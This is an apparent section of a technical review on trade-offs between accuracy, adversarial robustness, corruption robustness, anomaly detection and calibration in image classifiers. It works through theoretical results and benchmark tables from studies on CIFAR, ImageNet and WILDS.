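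In *S²-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) blend fractals only into patches cut from the most eye-catching parts of a picture. They report better results than PixMix and Outlier Exposure on all five measures: an mCE of 27.8, an mFR of 4.8, an adversarial error of 89.2, a calibration error of 7.1 and an AUROC of 90.4. Taken at face value, these results would put S²-FracMix alone on the CIFAR-100 front.

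There are reasons to wait before accepting that claim. The lead over Outlier Exposure in AUROC is 0.1 points. The figures for all the competing methods match the 2021 table to the last digit, so Islam and colleagues apparently copied them instead of retraining those networks under their own conditions. They also compare S²-FracMix's clean error of 19.8% with 22.6% for PixMix, but 22.6% is PixMix's result on ImageNet. Its error on CIFAR-100 was 20.3%, which would shrink the gap from 2.8 points to 0.5.

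## Why a gain on one measure can cost another

When a method gains on one measure and loses on another, as EDSR did with corruption robustness and anomaly detection on ImageNet, a results table can't show whether the loss was necessary. The loss is unavoidable if the data rule out any network that does well on both measures. Otherwise it comes from the methods tried so far, and a new method could move past the current Pareto front. Theory and experiments give at least a partial answer for three conflicts: adversarial robustness against accuracy, tolerance of altered images against detection of images unlike the training data, and softened labels against calibration.

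### The price of adversarial training

Networks that resist attacks usually make more errors on clean pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, put a number on this for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. For 90 of them, he found a published accuracy for the same architecture with standard training:

| Test | Networks | Average change in clean accuracy | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
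| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 | −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 | −6.9 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ budget 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | +0.4 |

Only one of the 90 robust networks was more accurate than its standard counterpart. Bunzel didn't retrain the standard networks, so the networks in each pair may also differ in training data and other details. But it is hard to dispute that robust training lowers accuracy, and in October 2026 *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

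### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem in which the conflict is forced. Each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

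The first feature is strong. If $p$ is 0.95, it gives the right label 95% of the time. The others are mostly noise, with an average shifted slightly towards the label.

Suppose there are 100 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.3. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 62% of the time. But their average varies much less than any one of them, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

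An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.6$ can shift each weak feature towards the wrong label, moving its mean from 0.3 to −0.3 for an input with label $+1$. The average of the weak features then gives the right label only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.6 can't flip its sign. With 10,000 weak features, an $\eta$ of 0.03 would give the same accuracy, and the attacker would need to change each feature by only 0.06.

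Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19, which gives these limits:

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the last row.

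The factor of 19 comes from inputs that look the same but have different labels. If an attacker changes 100 inputs with label $+1$, about 95 of them will have a strong feature of $+1$ and weak features that look like those of the other class. Among 100 ordinary inputs with label $-1$, about 5 look the same way because their strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, no matter how much training data it has. If it answers $+1$, it gets the 95 attacked inputs right and the 5 ordinary ones wrong.

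Real images may not resemble this problem, but Tsipras and colleagues found some similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them. A standard classifier trained on only the more strongly related pixels was robust without adversarial training. Adding more weakly related pixels raised its accuracy and reduced its robustness.

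"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports that the conflict between robustness and standard accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in this problem doesn't produce true adversarial examples. If an input's strong feature already points to the wrong class and the attacker shifts the weak feature to match, the "wrong" class becomes the most likely one. For a human, the equivalent would be an attack that really does make a cat look like a dog. The objection depends on how one defines an adversarial example, and the paper accepts that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

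### Errors and near misses

An attacked picture ends up with the wrong label for one of two reasons. Either the network already misclassified the original, or it classified the original correctly but the picture lay so close to a decision boundary that the attacker could push it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

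$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the error rate under attack, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ the natural error on clean pictures, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ the boundary error, the share of pictures that are right but within the attacker's reach of a boundary.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

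$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}\mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises the network if its output changes when an attacker replaces $x$ with a nearby $x'$, whatever the true label is. A larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on the second term. Zhang and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $1/\lambda$ and attacked it with PGD at a budget of about 8/255. Here are four of the ten, with the boundary error worked out by subtraction:

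| $1/\lambda$ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 42.3 | 55.3 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 51.8 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

As the weight rises, each added point of natural error removes less robust error. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 4.3 points of natural error and removes 18.2 points of robust error, a ratio of about four to one. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 5.3 points and removes only 6.0. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

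The equation doesn't force a trade-off, since both terms on the right could be zero. This requires a boundary that separates the classes and is too far from every picture for the attacker to push one across. Zhang and colleagues give an example where no such boundary exists. The inputs are points spread evenly along a line, and the label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that gets every point right must have a boundary at every switch, so the attacker can move any point across one, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half of them, but moving a point never changes its label, so the robust error is only 50%.

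### How far apart are real classes?

In that example the classes touch. To test whether classes in real data sets also touch, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each picture to the closest training picture with a different label, and recorded the smallest such distance in each data set. They used the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

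| Data set | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of its classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

A few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures were first set aside from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. *OCCAM* (2024) later found only 3 such duplicates among 20,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, 8 among 40,000 ImageNet pictures, and none in CIFAR-10.

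The closest pair of pictures in CIFAR-10 differs by about 54 of the 255 steps in at least one colour value. To make the two identical by changing both equally, an attacker would have to change that value by about 27 in each picture, but is allowed to change each value by at most 8.

Yang and colleagues prove that this much distance is enough for a classifier to make no errors, whether or not the pictures are attacked. The classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a picture from class $y$ starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. An attacker who moves it by at most $r$ can change each distance by at most $r$, so its own class is still at least as close as any other. On CIFAR-10, the attacked picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other.

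They also explain why the data of Tsipras and colleagues behave differently. Normal distributions extend indefinitely, so the two classes overlap, and the bound holds only if the attacker's budget is at least twice $\eta$. In real images, the usual budgets are well below the distance between classes.

The proof assumes a classifier with access to every possible member of each class, including pictures nobody has taken yet, whereas a real one is trained on 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover finite samples and so don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all future pictures. The proof's condition is also fairly easy to meet, because a CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values and two different photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. The result therefore removes one argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict, but it offers little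 guidance on how to train a robust classifier.

### Robust on the training pictures only

If a classifier can be both robust and accurate, current training should at least come close to producing one, and on the training pictures it does. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training pictures correctly, and about 93% when they were attacked. The network was therefore big enough to be both accurate and robust on pictures it had seen, but on the test pictures the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%.

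Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With one setting of TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. It also improved both for TRADES on CIFAR-10. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

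*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) suggests that the gap could be so hard to close because robust classifiers may need far more data. The paper proves this for a family of artificial problems. Each input has $d-1$ features that are $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is an arbitrary function of them, like a lookup table with $2^{d-1}$ entries. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

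An ordinary classifier can classify every example correctly from the sign of the last feature. A robust one can't use that feature, because an attacker can set it to zero, so it has to learn the lookup table. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, the proof uses 23 features, which gives the table about 4.2 million entries. The 50,000 training examples can fill in at most 1.2% of them. The classifier can only guess the rest, so no learning algorithm can average more than 50.6% robust accuracy over these problems.

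In this construction, inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one feature, so the classes are far apart. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but nobody could learn it from the data. The construction therefore addresses Yang and colleagues' argument without contradicting it.

Real pictures are surely less extreme than the construction, but Prach and Lampert report two similar findings on them. More training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they kept only the directions along which the pictures hardly vary, networks could still classify well, though not robustly. These directions correspond to the last feature in the construction, or to the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, and a network can no longer rely on them when it has to be robust.

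*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested how far robustness improves with more data and computing power. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 3 points above the previous best, by choosing network and training set sizes carefully and using better synthetic images. It also estimated that robust accuracy would level off below 100% with further scaling. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that the network got wrong.

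If an attack within the budget can change what a picture shows, some of the remaining robust error can't be removed, however far apart the original pictures are. Part of the gap in robust accuracy would then come from the test. Clean accuracy wouldn't necessarily fall, though a network trained on the altered pictures learns some labels that no longer fit.

The best networks have improved in both clean and robust accuracy since 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, about 6 and 31 percentage points higher than the network of Mądry and colleagues. So the early networks were well below any limit set by the data. A limit may still exist, but for these data sets the shortage of training data explains more of the lost accuracy than the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does.

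### Ignoring changes and noticing strangers

When a picture looks unusual, a robust network should still classify it correctly, while an anomaly detector should flag it. Training for one can harm the other in two ways.

Training for robustness can make anomaly detection worse by removing information the detector uses. Many augmentations train a network to give the same representation $h(x)$ to a picture and its altered copy. A detector that reads only $h(x)$ must then give both the same anomaly score. Suppose a network has been trained on horses but not zebras, and has also been trained to ignore surface patterns such as stripes. It may give a zebra the same representation as a horse, in which case no detector that reads only $h(x)$ could separate them.

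This loss is unavoidable only for foreign classes that differ from the known ones in the feature the network has learned to ignore. For example, a network can become robust to fog and still detect stripes. Even training on repainted textures isn't necessarily harmful, since SIN didn't lower the average AUROC on ImageNet in the PixMix comparison.

Training a network to detect anomalies can also make it less robust. Outlier Exposure and similar methods train the network to be uncertain about outliers. A noisy photograph of a cat is not an outlier, but it may look more like one than a clean photograph does, so the network can become uncertain about it too.

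Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, turn this second idea into a theorem. For a detector based on the maximum softmax probability, they prove that

$$\text{loss on shifted pictures} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{foreign}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} - \log K\right]^{1/2} - 2\,d$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the kind of network. The second term in Outlier Exposure's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, reaches its minimum of $\log K$ when the network gives all classes equal probability. The distance $d$ measures how differently networks of this kind can behave on shifted and foreign pictures.

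The bound comes from comparing the trained network with one that always gives all classes equal probabilities. Detection training makes the two agree on foreign pictures. If $d$ is small, networks that agree on foreign pictures must also roughly agree on shifted ones. The trained network then gives all classes nearly equal probabilities on a noisy picture of a cat, so its loss there is high.

For example, with ten classes, $\log K$ is 2.30. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each on every foreign picture, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is 4.15 and the middle term subtracts 1.92. If training flattens these probabilities to 0.19 for the first class and 0.09 for each of the others, the middle term subtracts only 0.25, so the guaranteed minimum loss on shifted pictures rises by about 1.7.

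This result doesn't prove that a conflict is unavoidable, for two reasons. First, the bound is uninformative if $d$ is large. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ should be limited, because some foreign pictures closely resemble the known classes and are the hard ones to detect. That is reasonable for zebras and horses, but less so for house numbers and noisy horses. Second, the theorem is about the cross-entropy loss, not the error rate. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.19 and every other class 0.09 has a high loss on a cat but still classifies it correctly. So it takes experiments to find out whether accuracy falls.

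### What happened to accuracy under noise

It fell a lot on the CIFAR data sets. Zhang and colleagues tested several detection methods on pictures with added Gaussian noise and on foreign pictures from other collections. In the table, "accuracy" covers only the noisy pictures, and "missed" is the FPR95, counted here as the share of foreign pictures mistaken for ordinary ones.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 missed | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 missed | ImageNet-200 accuracy | ImageNet-200 missed |
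|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.35 | 41.96 | 55.95 | 74.63 | 74.84 | 58.23 |
| Equal probabilities on outliers | 72.57 | 6.63 | 45.48 | 22.29 | 74.75 | 53.62 |
| High energy on outliers | 79.03 | 3.61 | 48.14 | 13.47 | 73.31 | 59.73 |
| SCONE | 78.80 | 7.02 | 56.73 | 47.60 | 74.91 | 52.52 |
| DUL | 88.01 | 5.89 | 56.27 | 12.49 | 75.59 | 49.14 |

All methods except standard training used a separate collection of outliers. On CIFAR-10, training with Outlier Exposure's loss (second row) cut the share of missed foreign pictures from 42% to under 7%, but accuracy under noise fell by almost 15 points. Clean accuracy only fell from 96.11% to 96.04%, so someone who checked only that would have missed the drop in accuracy under noise.

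The third row uses a different score, the energy $-\log\sum_k \exp(z_k)$, which training raises on outliers. This lowers each logit in proportion to its softmax probability. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the first accounts for 84% of the total decrease. The largest logit therefore falls fastest and the probabilities flatten, much as they do under Outlier Exposure.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of each detection term on CIFAR-10. With the equal-probability term, the smallest weight cut the share of foreign pictures missed from 35.2% to 8.4% but raised the error under noise from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger cut the share missed only to 5.6% and raised the error to 18.5%. With the energy term, the smallest weight reduced both the share missed, from 20.6% to 14.7%, and the error, from 9.55% to 9.46%. The errors in this experiment are lower than those in the main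 comparison, and it isn't clear why, so they are best compared only with one another.

On ImageNet-200, the equal-probability term lowers accuracy under noise by less than 0.1 points. SCONE, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a compromise between the two goals, beats standard training on both measures on ImageNet-200 and CIFAR-100. The conflict is severe in some settings and barely visible in others, so it doesn't seem inevitable.

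### A second kind of uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues observe that a softmax detector uses the same probabilities for detection and classification. The probabilities have to be spread across the classes to flag an image that belongs to none of them, but concentrated on one class to classify a noisy image. Their method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), adds a separate quantity for detection.

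In DUL, the network's outputs $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ describe a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The final probability of class $k$ is the mean, $\alpha_k / \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the outputs. With three classes, one picture might give outputs of 80, 15 and 5, and another 16, 3 and 1. Both have final probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, but the second distribution is about twice as spread out, so there is more uncertainty about whether those probabilities are right. Zhang and colleagues call this spread distributional uncertainty, and a detector can use it without changing the final probabilities.

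DUL takes a network that already classifies well and trains it further with three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\lambda\,\big\|\max(0,\ h_0 + m - h)\big\|_\tau + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)\right]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second raises the distributional uncertainty $h$ on outliers until it exceeds its starting value $h_0$ by a margin $m$ ($\tau$ only sets how the loss measures any shortfall). The third penalises the final probabilities $p$ on outliers for moving away from $p_0$, their values before this training, whereas Outlier Exposure flattens these probabilities.

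In the table, DUL has higher accuracy under noise than standard training on all three data sets and misses far fewer foreign pictures on the CIFAR sets. An extra experiment supports the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues added DUL's third term to the energy method on CIFAR-10, accuracy under noise rose from 79.0% to 87.5%, and missed pictures rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. When they added it to the equal-probability method, accuracy recovered to 87.4%, but missed pictures jumped from 6.6% to 29.6%. Training can't satisfy both terms there, because one pushes the probabilities on outliers to be flat and the other keeps them from changing.

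The main comparison uses only Gaussian noise as the shift, and DUL needs a collection of outliers. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of DUL's accuracy under noise was 3.3 points across runs, so its 0.3-point lead over standard training means little. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 0.09 points below standard training, so it is not strictly a Pareto improvement, though it would count as one with almost any tolerance for small losses.

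PixMix is also evidence that corruption robustness and anomaly detection don't have to conflict, since it improved both on all three of its data sets. It uses outside pictures too, but it trains the network to ignore them rather than to be uncertain about them. This shows that both measures can improve over standard training, but a real trade-off could still begin near the best achievable combinations of the two. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure still detects anomalies better than PixMix.

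### When labels become too soft

The third conflict arises between two methods that both soften the training labels. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, trained a large network on CIFAR-100 in eight ways, each with and without label smoothing. ShakeDrop, which appears in half of them, adds random noise inside the network during training. These are the expected calibration errors on clean pictures:

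| Training | Without label smoothing | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.00 | 2.51 |
| ShakeDrop | 8.01 | 2.53 |
| Cutout | 7.67 | 4.24 |
| Cutout and ShakeDrop | 6.63 | 1.45 |
| Mixup | 7.89 | 15.20 |
| Mixup and ShakeDrop | 7.28 | 15.85 |
| CutMix | 4.92 | 7.91 |
| CutMix and ShakeDrop | 2.46 | 5.26 |

Label smoothing improves calibration in the first four rows and worsens it in the last four, which all use Mixup or CutMix. Both methods blend the labels of two images.

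Chun and colleagues believe that the blended labels already lower the network's confidence, and that smoothing then makes it too low. For example, with 100 classes and the usual amount of smoothing, the targets for a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog drop from 0.70 and 0.30 to about 0.63 and 0.27, and the other 98 classes share the remaining 0.10. Training on such targets rarely rewards high confidence.

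Mixup's calibration error of 7.89 could mean too much confidence or too little, because calibration error has no sign. If each network errs in only one direction, its average confidence differs from its accuracy by its calibration error. The standard network, with an accuracy of 83.6% and a calibration error of 8.00, would then have an average confidence of about 91.6% if it is overconfident, as networks with standard training usually are. Smoothing would lower that by either 6 or 11 points, depending on whether the smoothed network is overconfident or underconfident. With Mixup and smoothing together, accuracy is 84.1% and calibration error is 15.20, which would put average confidence at 68.9%. Smoothing would therefore have lowered Mixup's confidence by about 8 points if Mixup alone was underconfident, or by 23 if it was overconfident. The smaller drop is in line with the standard network's,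 so Mixup alone was probably underconfident, unlike the standard network.

Adding smoothing to Mixup made some results worse but improved others. It cut the error under a simple one-step attack from 63.9% to 55.8%, and the anomaly detection error from 39.1% to 28.6%.

The loss in calibration is avoidable. The simplest fix is to use only one kind of softening. Temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 could also help by sharpening the probabilities.

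Getting calibration right on both clean and corrupted pictures is harder than getting it right on one kind. Confidence that is too low for clean pictures may be about right for corrupted ones, where accuracy is much lower. This may be why Mixup is so much better calibrated than the baseline in the PixMix comparison, which uses corrupted pictures. A temperature below 1, fitted on clean pictures, would also raise confidence on corrupted pictures and could undo some of that advantage. One temperature can suit both only if the network's confidence falls roughly as fast as its accuracy as pictures become more corrupted.

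## Do the measures rise together across many models?

If two safety measures inherently conflicted, then across a large collection of trained networks, those that did well on one would tend to do badly on the other. Chun and colleagues trained one architecture in 22 ways and found that no method was best throughout. Two later studies each covered hundreds of networks. One found that its metrics were mostly unrelated, while the other found that most of its metrics improve together. These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a correlation across networks from the effect of a training method.

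### One architecture, 22 ways to train it

All the CIFAR-100 networks of Chun and colleagues are PyramidNet-200s, a large convolutional design, so differences between them come from training. Sixteen of them, including the plain baseline, are the networks with and without label smoothing already compared on calibration. The other six include adversarial training, added Gaussian noise and two kinds of training on outliers. All six metrics are error percentages, so lower is better:

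| Metric | Baseline | Best value | Method with the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 16.45 | 13.49 | Cutout, ShakeDrop and label smoothing |
| Error under a one-step attack | 84.20 | 51.32 | Adversarial logit pairing |
| Error on corrupted pictures | 45.11 | 40.32 | Mixup, ShakeDrop and label smoothing |
| Error with a black square over the centre | 72.19 | 26.19 | Cutout and ShakeDrop |
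| Expected calibration error | 8.00 | 1.45 | Cutout, ShakeDrop and label smoothing |
| Anomaly detection error | 18.05 | 10.95 | CutMix |

Adversarial logit pairing is a form of adversarial training that also pushes the network to give similar logits to a clean picture and its attacked copy.

None of the 21 alternatives beats the baseline in all six columns. Five fall short of the baseline only on anomaly detection, and the combination of Cutout, ShakeDrop and label smoothing does so by just 0.35 points. Without the anomaly detection column, those five would count as Pareto improvements.

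The specialised methods helped mostly with the measure each was designed to improve. Adversarial training cut the error under attack from 84.2% to 51.8%, but was worse than the baseline on everything else. Adding Gaussian noise in training reduced the error on noisy pictures from 74.6% to 54.6%, but raised the error on blurred ones from 46.8% to 48.4%. Training on house numbers as outliers did badly even at anomaly detection, its intended purpose, with an error of 43.5%. Its error on clean pictures was 38.8%, so the training as a whole probably went wrong.

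To see whether the measures move together, we can compare the order of the networks on two metrics. Spearman's rank correlation does this. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ networks without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s places on the two metrics. For the sixteen networks without specialised training, the published errors give these values:

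- 0.84 between the error under attack and the error on corrupted pictures
- 0.13 between clean error and anomaly detection error
- −0.47 between the error on corrupted pictures and the error with a black square

Across the same sixteen networks, one pair of measures has a strong positive relationship, another has almost none and a third conflicts moderately. Plain Cutout accounts for some of the conflict, since it helps greatly with covered pictures but raises the error on corrupted ones. With only sixteen networks, chance alone gives a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty, so the −0.47 is weak evidence of a conflict.

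On ImageNet, Chun and colleagues tested only accuracy and robustness, using a ResNet-50. Six of the eleven alternatives, including label smoothing alone, beat the baseline on clean pictures, attacked pictures, covered pictures and all four groups of corruptions. Improving every measure looks much easier when uncertainty isn't measured.

### Over 500 networks on three practical tasks

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, used three tasks from WILDS instead of CIFAR or ImageNet. WILDS is a benchmark whose test pictures come from different places or times than the training pictures. In iWildCam, the network recognises 182 animal species in camera-trap photographs. In FMoW, it assigns satellite images to 62 kinds of land use, and in Camelyon17 it detects breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Corso and colleagues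 took 234 networks from earlier work and trained another 287.

They measured five properties:

- **Accuracy:** measured on ordinary test pictures.
- **Robustness to shift:** accuracy on changed pictures divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over two real changes and a mild version of the synthetic corruptions. A network that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.
- **Adversarial robustness:** the same ratio under AutoAttack, with a budget of 3/255.
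- **Calibration:** expected calibration error on both ordinary and changed pictures, rescaled so that higher is better.
- **Anomaly detection:** AUROC averaged over four detectors. The anomalies are pictures from the other tasks, images from another microscopy collection and pure noise.

Before calculating correlations, they sorted the networks into seven groups by method, such as ensembles or adversarial training, and subtracted the group's average on each metric from each network's score. This left the variation among networks that share a broad approach but differ in architecture, settings or random start.

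Most pairs of metrics then had an $R^2$ below 0.2, so one metric accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Corso and colleagues conclude that the five properties are largely independent. They link this to underspecification, the idea that training for one property leaves a large network free to vary in others. "Largely independent" is a little strong, because an $R^2$ of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. Still, many of their own networks had randomly chosen settings, and bad settings could easily have made every metric worse at once. That would have produced strong positive correlations, which most pairs did not show.

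The exceptions included robustness to shift and calibration, which rose together on all three tasks, mainly because of the networks that started from pre-trained weights. Accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative relationship. Other links appeared on only one task, such as the one between accuracy and calibration on Camelyon17.

Even if the metrics are unrelated within groups, a single method can still improve several of them. Corso and colleagues compared the groups and found these effects:

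| Approach | What improved | Exceptions and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles of up to five networks | accuracy, both kinds of robustness, calibration | anomaly detection hardly changed |
| Fine-tuning a pre-trained network | robustness to shift, calibration, anomaly detection | low adversarial robustness on Camelyon17 |
| AugMix or RandAugment | all four properties other than accuracy | little gain in accuracy |
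| Adversarial training | adversarial robustness | lower accuracy and robustness to shift on iWildCam |
| Temperature scaling | calibration | smaller gain on Camelyon17 |
| Losses that use known subgroups | no consistent gain | small calibration gain on iWildCam |

The combined score is the average of the five properties, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. On average over the three tasks, the best ensemble scored 0.12 higher than the best baseline, while the best augmented and the best fine-tuned networks each scored about 0.08 higher.

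These gains come from comparing the best network in one group with the best in another. A group with more networks, or more varied ones, is more likely to contain an unusually good one, so part of the gain could come from a wider search. The result for ensembles also depends on the detectors, which use only the combined output. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also serve as an anomaly score, but Corso and colleagues didn't test that.

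### 326 networks on ImageNet

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on nine dimensions. Six are accuracy, calibration error, number of parameters, and robustness to attacks, to corruptions and to other domains, such as sketches, renditions and silhouettes. The other three are class balance (how similar a classifier's accuracy and confidence are across classes), object focus (how little it depends on the background) and shape bias (how often it follows an object's shape when shape and texture indicate different classes).

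Hesse and colleagues call anomaly detection important but left it out because the result depends on which detector is used, and the best detector may differ between networks. They use "OOD robustness" to mean accuracy on pictures of familiar classes in other domains.

Their difficulty with detectors is real, since Corso and colleagues found that networks could rank quite differently under different detectors. They therefore averaged the results from four detectors, which is imperfect but keeps anomaly detection in the comparison. Leaving it out matters here because it was the one measure on which five of Chun and colleagues' CIFAR-100 methods failed to beat the baseline. All three studies also leave out prediction consistency.

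Across the 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found few trade-offs. More accurate networks tended to be more robust to attacks and other domains, better balanced across classes and less dependent on backgrounds. Robustness to attacks did not correlate significantly with robustness to corruptions or to other domains.

Hesse and colleagues list calibration as significantly related to only three of the other dimensions: robustness to other domains, class balance and shape bias. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that more accurate networks have significantly lower calibration error, which contradicts the list. In either case, a user can't assume that a network is well calibrated because it is accurate and robust.

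The correlations also change with the choice of networks. Convolutional networks that were more robust to attacks tended to be less robust to corruptions, whereas among transformers the two kinds of robustness tended to rise together. Pooling the two families hides both patterns, which helps explain why the overall correlation is close to zero. The negative relationship disappeared among convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

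Results from small collections can therefore be misleading. When Hesse and colleagues chose networks similar to those in an earlier study, the correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions was 0.65. In their full collection, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

### More accurate networks are more robust, but robust training costs accuracy

The positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness seems to contradict another result in the same study. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 adversarially trained networks with standard ones of the same or similar architecture. On average, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.52. Robustness here is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, so accuracy under attack rose from roughly 0.10 to 0.38.

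Both results can be true because adversarially trained networks are a small part of the collection. In an invented example, nine standard networks have accuracies of 70%, 72% and so on up to 86%. The share of accuracy that remains under attack rises in the same order, from 4% to 20% in steps of 2 points. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share is 1.

Now add an adversarially trained version of the best network, with an accuracy of 77% and a robustness of 55%. It is fifth from the bottom on accuracy and first on robustness, so its places differ by 5. The five more accurate networks each shift by one place. The sum of squared differences is $25 + 5 = 30$, and

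$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.82$$

The correlation is still strongly positive, although adversarial training cost 9 points of accuracy and gained 35 points of robustness.

Suppose instead that all nine networks have an adversarially trained version, each with the same drop in one measure and the same gain in the other. The correlation across the eighteen networks is then about −0.20. Training has the same effect as before, so the correlation differs only because the mix of networks does.

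The method of Corso and colleagues would give a different result. If we subtract each group's average from the scores of its nine networks, the standard and adversarially trained groups line up exactly and the correlation is 1. The subtraction removes the effect of adversarial training, which is entirely a difference between the group averages. Corso and colleagues' finding that the metrics are mostly independent within groups is therefore compatible with the training methods having strong effects, good or bad.

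The correlation across networks is somewhat useful for picking a network from a public library, because it shows what other properties are likely to come with high accuracy. Deciding how to train a network requires the matched comparison.

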